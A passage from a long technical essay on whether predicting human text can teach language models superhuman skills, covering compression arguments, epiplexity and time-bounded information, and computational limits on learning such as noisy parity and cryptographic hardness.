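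Sutskever later became more pessimistic on that point. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview with Patel, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer by practising for 10,000 hours but does not become equally good at other things. He noted that the supply of pretraining data is finite, and doubted that making the training a hundred times larger would transform everything. These remarks count against applying his earlier argument about an ideal network to the networks people have built, though they do not refute the argument itself.

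### The ideal compressor

In *An Observation on Generalization*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023, Sutskever gave his reasons for expecting prediction to teach other skills. He wanted to explain why a model trained on one objective, prediction, also gets better at tasks its developers never specified. He tried to do so by treating prediction as compression.

Let X be a large collection of text and Y a smaller file containing the task that someone cares about, such as questions with their answers. Let C be the length of a file after compression. A good compressor should be able to compress the two together at least as well as separately:

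C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

Any saving comes from regularities that the two files share and that the compressor has found. Sutskever mentions simple ciphers as a case where this can work without any solved examples. Suppose X consists of English novels and Y is a 10,000-character English message in a substitution cipher. A compressor that uses only letter frequencies, at Shannon's 4.14 bits per character, needs about 41,400 bits for the message. A compressor that has learned English words from the novels could find the key, store it in 88 bits, and encode the message at Shannon's 2.6 bits per character. Solving the cipher would therefore shorten the file to about 26,100 bits.

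Sutskever then asks how good a compressor could possibly be. The best conceivable one would shorten each file x to its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). For any ordinary compressor C, one can write a program that contains the decompressor and the compressed file, so

K(x) ≤ C(x) + the length of the decompressor + a constant.

The ideal compressor can therefore never do much worse than any other. Sutskever calls this low "regret", because no other method could have got much more out of the same data. The text's contribution to the task is K(Y) − K(Y | X), where K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. Up to a small correction, K(X and Y together) equals K(X) + K(Y | X), so a compressor that finds the shortest description of all the data at once has found everything in X that could help to shorten the description of Y.

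An ideal compressor would use even regularities that no writer had noticed. Before Kepler, astronomers compiled tables of Mars's position on many nights. A program that stored a few numbers describing an elliptical orbit, and then corrected for measurement errors, could be shorter than one that stored every position. With enough accurate observations, the ideal compressor would use Kepler's laws or something equivalent, even if the astronomers who made the tables believed in circular motion. Silver and Sutton say that a system trained on old texts would have reasoned as people did at the time. That may be true of a model that imitates old explanations, but not of an ideal compressor whose data includes the observations.

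No such compressor can exist, because K is uncomputable. Sutskever acknowledges this and bases his case for real models on an analogy, in which a neural network is a small computer and training searches through the programs it could run. He suggests that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor, which would explain why they work better. This is not a theorem, and Zenil and colleagues emphasise that log loss by itself does not favour short programs.

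Sutskever's own evidence is a 2020 project in which OpenAI trained networks to predict the next pixel of an image. As the networks improved, a simple classifier using their internal values also got better at recognizing what the image showed. It reached 99% accuracy on one standard set of small pictures, though on a harder set the method fell slightly short of the best alternatives at the time. The project supports his claim that prediction teaches other skills. But people easily recognize objects in pictures, so the project does not directly support the idea that those skills can exceed human ones.

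### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit agrees with Yudkowsky that predicting the internet remains difficult even after a model reaches human level. But he objects to the step in the post where Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are training on a harder task than being a human, and infers from this that they are unlikely to think as humans do.

People face unlimited problems too, and we don't conclude that every person has unlimited abilities. Kulveit says that human brains, among other things, predict what their senses will report. Astral Codex Ten describes a neuroscience theory that the brain learns mainly by adjusting itself to predict what it will sense next. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, because either would require understanding everything in the universe that anyone can understand. A friend of Kulveit's, for example, worked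 on the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions.

We can therefore infer very little about what a system will learn from what would minimise the loss. Kulveit notes that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn little about those people by imagining a mind that could succeed. Real systems have limited resources and have to use them where they will reduce the error most. Christiano illustrates the same problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which the players see each other's moves in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that ignores the encrypted move and wins a third of its games has not done anything impressive.

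In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answers that he meant that being an actual human is not enough to do what GPTs are training to do. He was responding to people who say that training on human text limits a model to human ability, not comparing how a perfect mind would perform the two tasks. Kulveit accepts that those people are wrong, but still thinks that ranking the tasks by difficulty makes no sense. He points out that his phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and he cannot, but that this does not make the phone more intelligent.

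A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes Yudkowsky's point without the ranking. The reviewer asks whether a model with roughly human abilities would still lower its loss by becoming more capable. In Yudkowsky's examples it would, so the training objective still rewards improvement at human level. Yudkowsky confirmed elsewhere in the discussion that this was close to what he meant. Kulveit replied that he had never disputed the broad claim.

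This version is enough to refute the claim that predicting human text never rewards abilities humans lack. It doesn't show that training will produce those abilities, or that a model would use them to answer questions. Another reviewer complains that the post's title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while its examples are only about the task they are trained on. Kulveit does regard GPT-4 as superhuman in breadth, since no one person could model the writing of all humanity. He compares it to Amazon's recommendation system, which serves hundreds of millions of customers better than any one person could, though someone who studied a single customer closely would probably serve that customer better.

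Christiano asks where a model's useful abilities come from. He compares asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out with asking it to predict how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. To the extent that the second method gives better forecasts, the model is benefiting from reasoning steps that people worked out and it learned to copy. Christiano thinks each method is better in some respects, and that a nearly perfect predictor would have little use for the human steps. But he expects AI to transform the world well before any model is close to perfect, so he considers the question empirical for the models that matter.

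## The view that information depends on the observer's compute

The primes on Yudkowsky's imaginary web page add about 500 bits of information, but only for a predictor that cannot factor. Finzi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and New York University published a general theory of such cases in January 2026. They argue that the amount of information in data depends on how much computation the observer can do, and so does the division of that information into learnable structure and unlearnable noise.

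They use the theory to question some common beliefs about learning: that processing data cannot create information, that the order of the data doesn't affect how much information it contains, and that a model trained on log loss can at best match the process that generated its data. These beliefs rest on correct theorems, but the theorems assume an observer with unlimited computation.

### Pseudorandom generators and one-way functions

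A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a much longer string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Ordinary software depends on such programs. For example, the numerical library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Cryptographers count a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Let G turn a seed of k bits into n bits, and let D be any polynomial-time test that reads n bits and answers 1 or 0. The advantage of the test is

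| Pr[D(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[D(coin tosses) = 1] |.

G is a pseudorandom generator if the advantage of every such test shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this holds exactly when no polynomial-time program that has read part of the output can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Any language model that runs in polynomial time, however large, would therefore stay at a loss of almost exactly one bit per binary digit when trained on such strings.

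Suppose the generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string. There are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of any output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Counting only programs that run quickly does not change this bound, because the generator is fast. By these measures the string contains almost no information. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed and store the right one, but any realistic observer has to store the string almost bit by bit.

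Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A function f is one-way if it is quick to compute, but any polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Liu and Pass (2020) linked cryptography directly to compression in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if no efficient program can compute, for nearly all strings, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string within a polynomial time limit.

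Cryptographers have many candidates for one-way functions, but whether any exist is an open question. Liu and Pass (2023), in *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, call it "arguably the most important problem in Cryptography". If none exist, much of the theory below would fail. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that, in this case, an efficient learner could learn to predict any sequence that a time-limited process generates. Under the same assumption, Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima prove a theorem relating the length of a string's shortest fast randomised description to its Shannon information. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also relates that length, on average, to unbounded Kolmogorov complexity. Without one-way functions, the gap between bounded and unbounded observers, on which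 Finzi and colleagues build, would largely close.

### A two-part code with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues separate structure from noise using the minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed. A description of data has two parts, a model and the data encoded with that model's probabilities, and the best model is the one that makes the total shortest. A more complex model is better only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model's description.

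They add a limit on time. A T-time model is a program P that can do two things with strings of length n, each within T(n) steps. Given any string x, it outputs a probability P(x), and given a supply of coin tosses, it produces strings with those same probabilities. Let X be the whole dataset, treated as a random draw from its source, and let P* be the T-time model that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

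where |P| is the program's length in bits. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them. The two parts of the minimum are the quantities the theory is about:

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] and S_T(X) = |P*|.

H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random under the best model an observer with limited compute can run. S_T is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the length of that model, and it measures the structure the observer can extract.

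For example, suppose that only four programs are worth considering for a dataset of a million bits:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as coin tosses | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Short and fast | 5,000 | 800,000 | 805,000 |
| Long and fast | 60,000 | 760,000 | 820,000 |
| Slow | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |

For an observer without time to run the slow program, the short, fast one gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 800,000 bits. An observer with enough time uses the slow program and finds more structure (20,000 bits) and less noise (700,000 bits). The result also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as much data from the same source, the long, fast program gives a total of 7,660,000 bits and the short one 8,005,000, so the first observer's epiplexity rises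 from 5,000 to 60,000 bits.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program models them as well as any other. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when the data contains regularities that take many bits to describe but shorten the encoding of the data by even more. Raising the time limit T never increases the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, S_T + H_T, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. The sum is never below the Shannon entropy.

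The requirement that a model output probabilities matters for the imitation argument, which assumes that the ideal model is a copy of the process behind the data. A process that writes data only has to choose some hidden cause z and work out its consequences. To find the probability of a finished string x, one has to consider every cause that could have led to it:

P(x) = Σ P(z) P(x | z), summed over all z.

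For the pseudorandom generator, z is the seed and the sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms. The true distribution still has the lowest possible log loss, as in the imitation argument, but perhaps no program can output its probabilities in the time available. The best model that runs in that time may then work quite differently from the process that produced the data.

### How computation can create randomness

The theory's clearest theorem concerns pseudorandom strings. Let U_k be a random seed of k bits, and let ε(k) be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has against the generator G. For observers limited to polynomial time,

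n − 2 − nε(k) < H_poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c and S_poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a fixed constant. To such an observer, a million-bit output contains very nearly a million bits of noise and next to no structure, although its Shannon entropy is no more than the length of the seed.

The proof shows that a good model of the generator could also be used to tell its output from coin tosses. If a model encodes an n-bit string in n − t bits or fewer, saving at least t bits, it must give that string a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and n coin tosses produce one of them with a probability of at most 2^(−t). The generator can produce one only slightly more often, by at most ε(k), because otherwise we could tell its output from coin tosses by checking the model's probability. Adding these limits for every t from 1 to n gives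 an average saving of less than 1 + nε(k) bits, plus at most one bit for rounding. A program much longer than the trivial one, which treats the data as coin tosses, would therefore add more bits than it saved.

A second theorem follows almost immediately:

H_poly(G(U_k)) − H_poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c.

The seed has a time-bounded entropy of about k bits and the output has about n, so a deterministic program has created roughly n − k bits. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity cannot grow like this. The data processing inequality still holds, because the longer string contains no information about the rest of the world that the seed lacked.

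Some transformations can add only a little to the total. If a program f can undo a transformation, one can encode the transformed data by applying f and then using the old model, so the total description grows by at most |f| plus a constant, provided the time limit also allows for running f. Saving a novel in another file format therefore adds hardly anything. Finzi and colleagues advise people who generate synthetic training data to avoid transformations that are easy to reverse. Their theorem does not show that hard-to-reverse transformations will help, though, because the information added in the theorem is noise, like the output of a random number generator, and studying it does not improve any skill.

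### Why the order of the data matters

For Shannon entropy, learning X and then Y gives the same total as learning Y and then X:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y).

Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality can fail for an observer limited to polynomial time. Their theorem uses a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that pairs every n-bit input with a different n-bit output. (This assumes slightly more than that one-way functions exist.) Let X be random and Y = f(X). For every constant c, once n is large enough,

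H_poly(Y) + H_poly(X | Y) > H_poly(X) + H_poly(Y | X) + c log n.

If X comes first, the loss on X is n bits, and the loss on Y is then almost zero because the observer can compute Y from X. If Y comes first, the loss on Y is also n bits, since Y is just as random as X, but X is still hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct X a probability of q on average. Drawing one sample from the model would then invert f with probability q, so q must be negligible. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, the average loss on X is at least log₂ 1/q. If no efficient program can invert f more than one time in a trillion, putting Y first adds at least about 40 bits of loss, apart from a constant. The prime numbers on the web page are an example of the same effect.

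By Bayes' theorem, P(x) P(y | x) equals P(y) P(x | y). They also show that an efficient model that predicts the easy direction of a one-way permutation well must violate this equality for at least one pair of values, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n. No amount of training data would remove this limit on efficient predictors.

Researchers have observed that language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse. Finzi and colleagues cite this as evidence that order matters in ordinary data too. The observation fits their theory, but the theorem covers only one-way permutations and doesn't show that a similar mechanism operates in prose.

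### How much structure computation can create

A model becomes more capable by learning structure, but the proven results about structure are weaker. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, then for some series of data sources, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the size of the data in bits. For a billion bits, log₂ n is only about 30. They call this "a very modest amount of structural information", but note that estimates of epiplexity for natural data grow much faster.

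The proof works by counting programs. It uses a family of functions, one for each m-bit key, that are quick to compute with the key but look like tables of random numbers without it. The data consists of a random input followed by the function's output, which a program containing the key can predict perfectly. There are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, and each can predict well for only a negligible share of the keys, because otherwise it could be used to tell the functions from random tables. So for some keys none of these programs predicts well, and the best model must be longer than log₂ m bits. The proof doesn't identify those keys, so it gives no concrete example.

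It also doesn't show that a model can contain more structure than the process that made the data. In this construction, the generating program has to contain the m-bit key. The same program can output the correct probabilities quickly, so the best model is at most a constant number of bits longer than the generator.

Finzi and colleagues offer the stronger claim as a conjecture. Suppose that a generator G runs within a time limit T₁ and an observer has a slightly larger limit T₂. One might expect that

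S_T₂(G(U_k)) ≤ |G| + c₁

for some constant c₁ that works for every generator, since the observer has time to do everything the generator does. They write that it "seems likely" that no such constant exists. Their reason is that a predictor has to work backwards from consequences to causes. With unlimited time it could try every cause, which takes only a short program. With limited time it needs some cleverer method, and since there is probably no single method for all problems, each new kind of problem may require additional code. They arrive at the conjecture from experiments with two simple processes, a cellular automaton (a row of cells that a fixed rule updates) and random Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before).

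AlphaZero illustrates this view. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, but the search would take far too long. AlphaZero instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters, which contains knowledge about positions that the exhaustive search would not need. The rules and the training procedure describe the network briefly, but someone with only that description must repeat thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips before making a move.

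Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the question about human text. The process that produces the text includes every writer's brain and the world they describe, so |G| is enormous, and any model we can build will be much simpler. Such a model could still contain a method that none of the writers had. The theory removes a general reason for thinking this impossible, but it doesn't predict which methods a model will find.

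### Earlier measures of structure and usable information

Epiplexity has several predecessors. According to *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), Kolmogorov himself wanted to separate structural from random information, and proposed a measure in 1973. Later researchers developed his idea under the name of sophistication. In one simple version, the sophistication of a string x is the smallest K(S) of any set S in which x is a typical member, meaning that

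K(x | S) > log₂ |S| − c.

A million coin tosses are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which a very short program describes, so their sophistication is low.

Sophistication puts no limit on running time, so an intricate pattern counts as simple if simple laws would eventually produce it. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that it cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity above that limit. The same applies to sophistication, which makes it hard to find examples of highly sophisticated strings even though they exist.

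Finzi and colleagues show that the most direct way of adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication fails. The "model" can always be a small interpreter that runs any program it receives and stops when time is up. The rest of the description then counts as data, so every string has roughly the same low sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this because its models must output probabilities. To find the probability of a string, such an interpreter would have to find the programs that produce it.

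Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) does take time into account, by counting the steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string. Random strings are shallow because a program can simply print them. Simple patterns are also shallow, but the result of a long computation may be deep. Depth is a property of the string, so it does not measure how the string looks to an observer who has time for fewer steps.

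Cryptographers have measures that do depend on the observer. As defined by Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby (1999), a source has high computational pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source that really has high entropy. The n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator therefore has about n bits of pseudoentropy. Pseudoentropy is closely related to time-bounded entropy but has no counterpart to epiplexity, because it measures only how random the data appears.

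The nearest predecessor in machine learning is V-information, from *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu and colleagues, 2020). Let V be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves,

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f(Y | X)], over all f in V,

and the V-information from X to Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers this loss. For an observer who cannot break a cipher, an encrypted letter has no V-information about the original, while the decrypted letter has a great deal. Processing can therefore increase usable information, contrary to what the data processing inequality might lead one to expect.

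V-information limits the time needed to use a predictor but not the time needed to find it. V might contain a network whose parameters happen to be just right, but which nobody could find without endless data and computation. Finzi and colleagues instead want a single limit to cover both. In their formal definition, a program can contain the results of earlier training, which adds to its length, or it can carry out the training itself, which adds to its running time. Neither the length nor the time includes the effort of finding the best program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available, independently of how learning is carried out.

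### Measuring epiplexity

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and estimate how many bits it would take to describe a trained one. Listing its parameters would use more bits than necessary. For example, a billion-parameter network trained on only a few sentences has learned very little, and those sentences and the training procedure are enough to describe it.

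Their simpler estimate uses prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of training data with the network's current probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They then do the same with the next piece. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, and the number of bits sent is the sum of all the losses along the way. To isolate the network's share, one subtracts what the data would have cost with the final network. The estimate is therefore the area under the loss curve above its final value:

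|P| ≈ Σ (loss at step i − final loss), summed over the training steps.

Suppose we train the same network on three datasets of six million tokens each, and record the average loss in bits per token for each successive million:

| Data | Losses | Sum (million bits) | Six times the final loss | Estimated epiplexity (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
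| One repeated phrase | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| English text | 6.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 4.8 |

The network learns nothing from the random symbols and quickly learns everything about the repeated phrase. The final loss on the text is between the other two, but it is still falling, and the network has absorbed about 4.8 million bits by the end. A full estimate repeats this for networks of many sizes and selects the one with the shortest two-part code at each level of computation.

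Finzi and colleagues say that this estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit on the length of a shortest possible description from another, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit itself. The subtraction also relies on a rule about Kolmogorov complexity that can fail when computing time is limited. Even if a description of the estimated length exists, it might take too long to run.

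They therefore also use requential coding, which *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. It produces an actual code for a "student" network with the help of a "teacher" network that has usually learned from real data. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate texts from its own distribution. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, so that the accepted text is a random sample from the teacher. The code records only the candidate's number, and the student trains on that text. A receiver with the same untrained student and the same source of pseudorandom numbers can regenerate the candidates, pick out the recorded ones and repeat the training without the teacher.

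The number takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. If the two agree, the first candidate will do. If they differ by ten bits, it may take about a thousand candidates to find a suitable one, and a number of that size takes ten bits to write. The length of the whole code is therefore close to

Σ D(teacher‖student), summed over the training steps.

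The code is short because it doesn't preserve the original training text. Any sample from the teacher works, so the code uses bits only where the teacher adds information.

Finzi and colleagues found that the area under the loss curve is typically several times larger than the requential estimate, but that the two usually rank similar datasets the same way. They used requential coding to compare web text, chess games and small greyscale photographs. The text had the most epiplexity and the photographs the least. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues report that among networks with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes, which makes the number of parameters a poor guide to how much a network has learned. All these results come from particular kinds of network, and a different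 kind of program might find structure that those networks miss.

### The size of the dataset as a limit

More computation usually lets a network extract more structure from a dataset, but the amount levels off when measured by the prequential estimate. Suppose the dataset has 𝒟 tokens and the network has trained on D tokens from the same source. If further training lowers the final loss by a small amount δ, it shortens the encoding of the dataset by 𝒟δ bits. It also lengthens the description of the network by Dδ bits, because the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows. Further training therefore shortens the total description only until D equals 𝒟, even if computation is unlimited.

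Finzi and colleagues combine this with scaling laws, formulas that researchers have fitted to the losses of many trained networks. In these formulas, the part of the loss that comes from having too little data is (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. With unlimited computation the epiplexity approaches

S_∞ = (β / (1 − β)) · D₀^β · 𝒟^(1−β).

The calculation for text uses β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. With these values, a trillion tokens give about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, which is only about 3% of the two-part code. Ten times as much text would give about 5.2 times as much structure. These figures depend on the heuristic estimate and on a formula fitted to much smaller experiments, so they indicate a rough scale at best.

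The limit also applies only to networks that keep improving in this regular way. With vastly more computation, a much shorter program might predict the data better, for instance by simulating the physics of the world in which people write. Epiplexity would then fall as computation grew. Finzi and colleagues expect such programs to remain out of reach of any physically possible observer.

### Structure and usefulness

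Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not how useful that structure is. A model could learn a lot about the layout of old telephone directories without getting better at mathematics. Finzi and colleagues repeatedly warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

Finzi and colleagues report some encouraging evidence from language models. Jiang and colleagues (2025) had trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, using a method that favours whichever kinds of text the model is currently learning fastest. The method led to better results on a set of seven tasks than ordinary sampling did, and Finzi and colleagues calculated that it also led to higher epiplexity. But this compares two ways of choosing data, and the method might have improved results for reasons other than higher epiplexity.

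*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) shows how structure and usefulness can diverge. It studies a substitute for epiplexity that takes less compute to calculate and scores how widely a network's internal representation of an image spreads over different directions. The paper constructs two representations with identical scores. A simple classifier can label every example correctly using the first, but does no better than chance using the second.

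They also trained image networks on about 1.3 million photographs. A separate, fixed network could predict one version's representations well, reducing the prediction error by 83.5%. For another version, the reduction was only 18.6%, yet a simple classifier using that version's representations identified 7.0% of test images correctly, compared with 3.3% for the more predictable version. All of these networks were weak after such brief training, and the error reductions are only a substitute for measuring epiplexity. The constructed example is stronger evidence because it shows that the substitute score alone is not enough to tell whether what a network has learned will help with a given task.

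## The view that finite compute blocks the hard skills

The definition of epiplexity leaves out the compute needed to find the best program, but training a network is a search for one. The training data might imply a skill that the network could perform but that no feasible amount of training would produce.

### Ten hidden bits out of fifty

Learning theorists often illustrate the problem with parity. Each training example is a row of 50 random bits followed by a label. Someone has secretly picked 10 of the 50 positions, and the label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees only the rows and labels, and has to predict the labels of new rows.

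There are 10,272,278,170 ways to pick 10 positions out of 50, so about 33 bits identify the right one. Each label rules out about half of the wrong candidates that remain. After 50 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is less than 1 in 100,000. An observer with unlimited compute would then predict every later label correctly, and so would a small network with the right parameters.

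The task is hard because getting most of the positions right doesn't improve the predictions. If a learner has nine of the ten positions right and one wrong, its prediction is correct only when the bit it wrongly included equals the bit it missed. That happens half the time, which is also how often a learner with no correct positions predicts correctly.

This is a serious problem for statistical-query methods, which learn only from averages over many examples and know each average only to within some tolerance. Ordinary network training is similar, because each update uses the average effect of small parameter changes on a batch of examples. Suppose the learner measures how strongly some quantity g(x), between −1 and 1, correlates with the label. Let χ_S(x) be the parity of the bits in a set of positions S, written as +1 or −1. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so

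Σ E[g(x) χ_S(x)]² ≤ 1, summed over all candidate sets S.

At most 10,000 candidates can therefore have a correlation with g larger than 0.01. If the tolerance is 0.01, the learner will nearly always get an answer of roughly zero, which rules out only those candidates, so it needs about a million queries to work through all ten billion. Measuring an average that precisely takes about 10,000 examples, so the total work is again about ten billion steps. Changing the tolerance changes the number of queries and the number of examples each one needs, but their product stays about the same.

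According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), about k log n examples are enough to determine k hidden positions out of n, but finding them takes about nᵏ statistical queries at a constant noise level. A modern computer can easily run ten billion steps, but the number of steps grows very quickly. With 50 hidden positions out of 500, about 230 bits are still enough to identify the right set of positions, but there are 2 × 10⁶⁹ sets to search.

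### Why noise removes the shortcut

If every label is correct, algebra avoids the search. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is one of the hidden ones and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation,

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₅₀s₅₀ = label (counting only odd or even),

and one can add equations together to cancel unknowns, as in school algebra. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs a little over 50 examples and something like 50³, or 125,000, simple operations. It works because it uses each example exactly, which a method that sees only averages cannot do.

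Now suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong. Adding two equations gives a wrong result 9.5% of the time, because either label may be the bad one. For a sum of m equations the error rate is

(1 − 0.9ᵐ) / 2,

which reaches 46% when m is 25. After that much cancelling, the result is hardly better than a coin toss. Yet the noise barely reduces the information in the data. Each label still carries about 0.71 bits, so in principle about 47 examples contain enough information, compared with 33 before.

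For 50 positions, one can still keep trying new batches of 50 labels until one has no errors, since about 8% of batches have none. For 500 positions, only about one batch of 500 labels in 140 billion has no errors. Barak and colleagues report the general belief that even very slight noise forces any algorithm to take a number of steps that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Michael Alekhnovich first stated this conjecture explicitly in 2003, and cryptographers have built ciphers on it, but nobody has proved it.

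### What gradient descent does on small parities

Barak and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained many kinds of network, from single artificial neurons to small transformers (the design behind today's language models), on rows of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. The networks had no information about how many positions mattered. Every kind of network had some setting at which it learned the rule perfectly in at least a fifth of the runs, though a few, including the transformers, needed larger batches. The number of training steps grew roughly as the theory of statistical queries predicts, and faster still for longer rows.

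In most runs accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that training was following a small, steady signal. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early by luck, and no run in a large number of trials did. In a simple case, the average gradient at the start of training is slightly larger for the hidden positions than for the others. With k hidden positions out of n, the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. For four hidden positions out of 50 that is about 125,000, ignoring constant factors, and each further hidden position multiplies the number by about 50.

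A network can be learning even while its loss curve is flat. Gradient descent can find a hidden rule without hints, but it needs roughly as much compute as the theory requires.

In theory, gradient descent could sometimes need less compute. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), by the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, proves that gradient descent can imitate any method of learning from examples, including Gaussian elimination, if it calculates gradients precisely enough for the size of its batches. But the known constructions for parity start from a carefully designed network, whereas developers start from random parameters.

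### Ciphers, memory and weak signals

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that learning some simple kinds of function is as hard as breaking well-known ciphers. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of a private key can easily decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make any number of training examples by encrypting messages and pairing each result with its original. A learning algorithm that could work out from these examples how to decrypt new messages would break the cipher. Using the skill takes little compute, because decryption with the private key takes a fraction of a second.

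Their result limits every polynomial-time learning method, including those that use examples one by one. It applies even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Like the theory of epiplexity, it depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography.

Limits due to memory can be proved without such an assumption. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) considers a learner that reads random parity examples one at a time and can return only to those it has stored. In this version, the hidden set can contain any number of the n positions. Raz proves that a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. Gaussian elimination needs only a modest number of examples because it stores about n equations of n bits each. Trying every candidate in turn requires little more than n bits of memory, but exponentially many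 examples.

The core of the proof is about learners that remember only a set of equations. To identify the secret, such a learner must collect many equations from one particular small family, and a random new example is exponentially unlikely to supply one. Most of the proof shows that any other use of memory can do little better. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), later work extended the bound to secrets with few hidden positions. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a weaker bound for learners that read the examples twice.

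Lack of memory probably doesn't hold back a large language model on problems like this. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits of memory, which exceeds Raz's threshold for any row shorter than about 630,000 bits. His theorem matters more because it proves, whatever turns out to be true of ciphers, that the same data can be sufficient for one learner and useless to another.

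Statisticians have found a milder gap in the everyday task of finding a few variables that vary together in a large, noisy table. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) argues that fast algorithms need a stronger pattern than an exhaustive search does. The paper assumes that the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutual friends in a random network, is hard. An example is a network of a million people where a coin toss decides whether any two are friends. The largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly makes 50 people all friends with each other, an exhaustive search could pick them out, but the known fast methods need a hidden group of around 1,000. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (Wang, Berthet and Samworth,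 2014) bases similar limits on the weaker assumption that finding the whole group is infeasible.

In these cases, limited compute makes a skill harder to learn but not impossible, since a clearer pattern or more data can make up for the lack of compute.

### What a transformer can compute in one step

A network may be unable to perform some skills in a single prediction, however long it trains. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in parallel. A longer input gives it more positions to process but no more layers.

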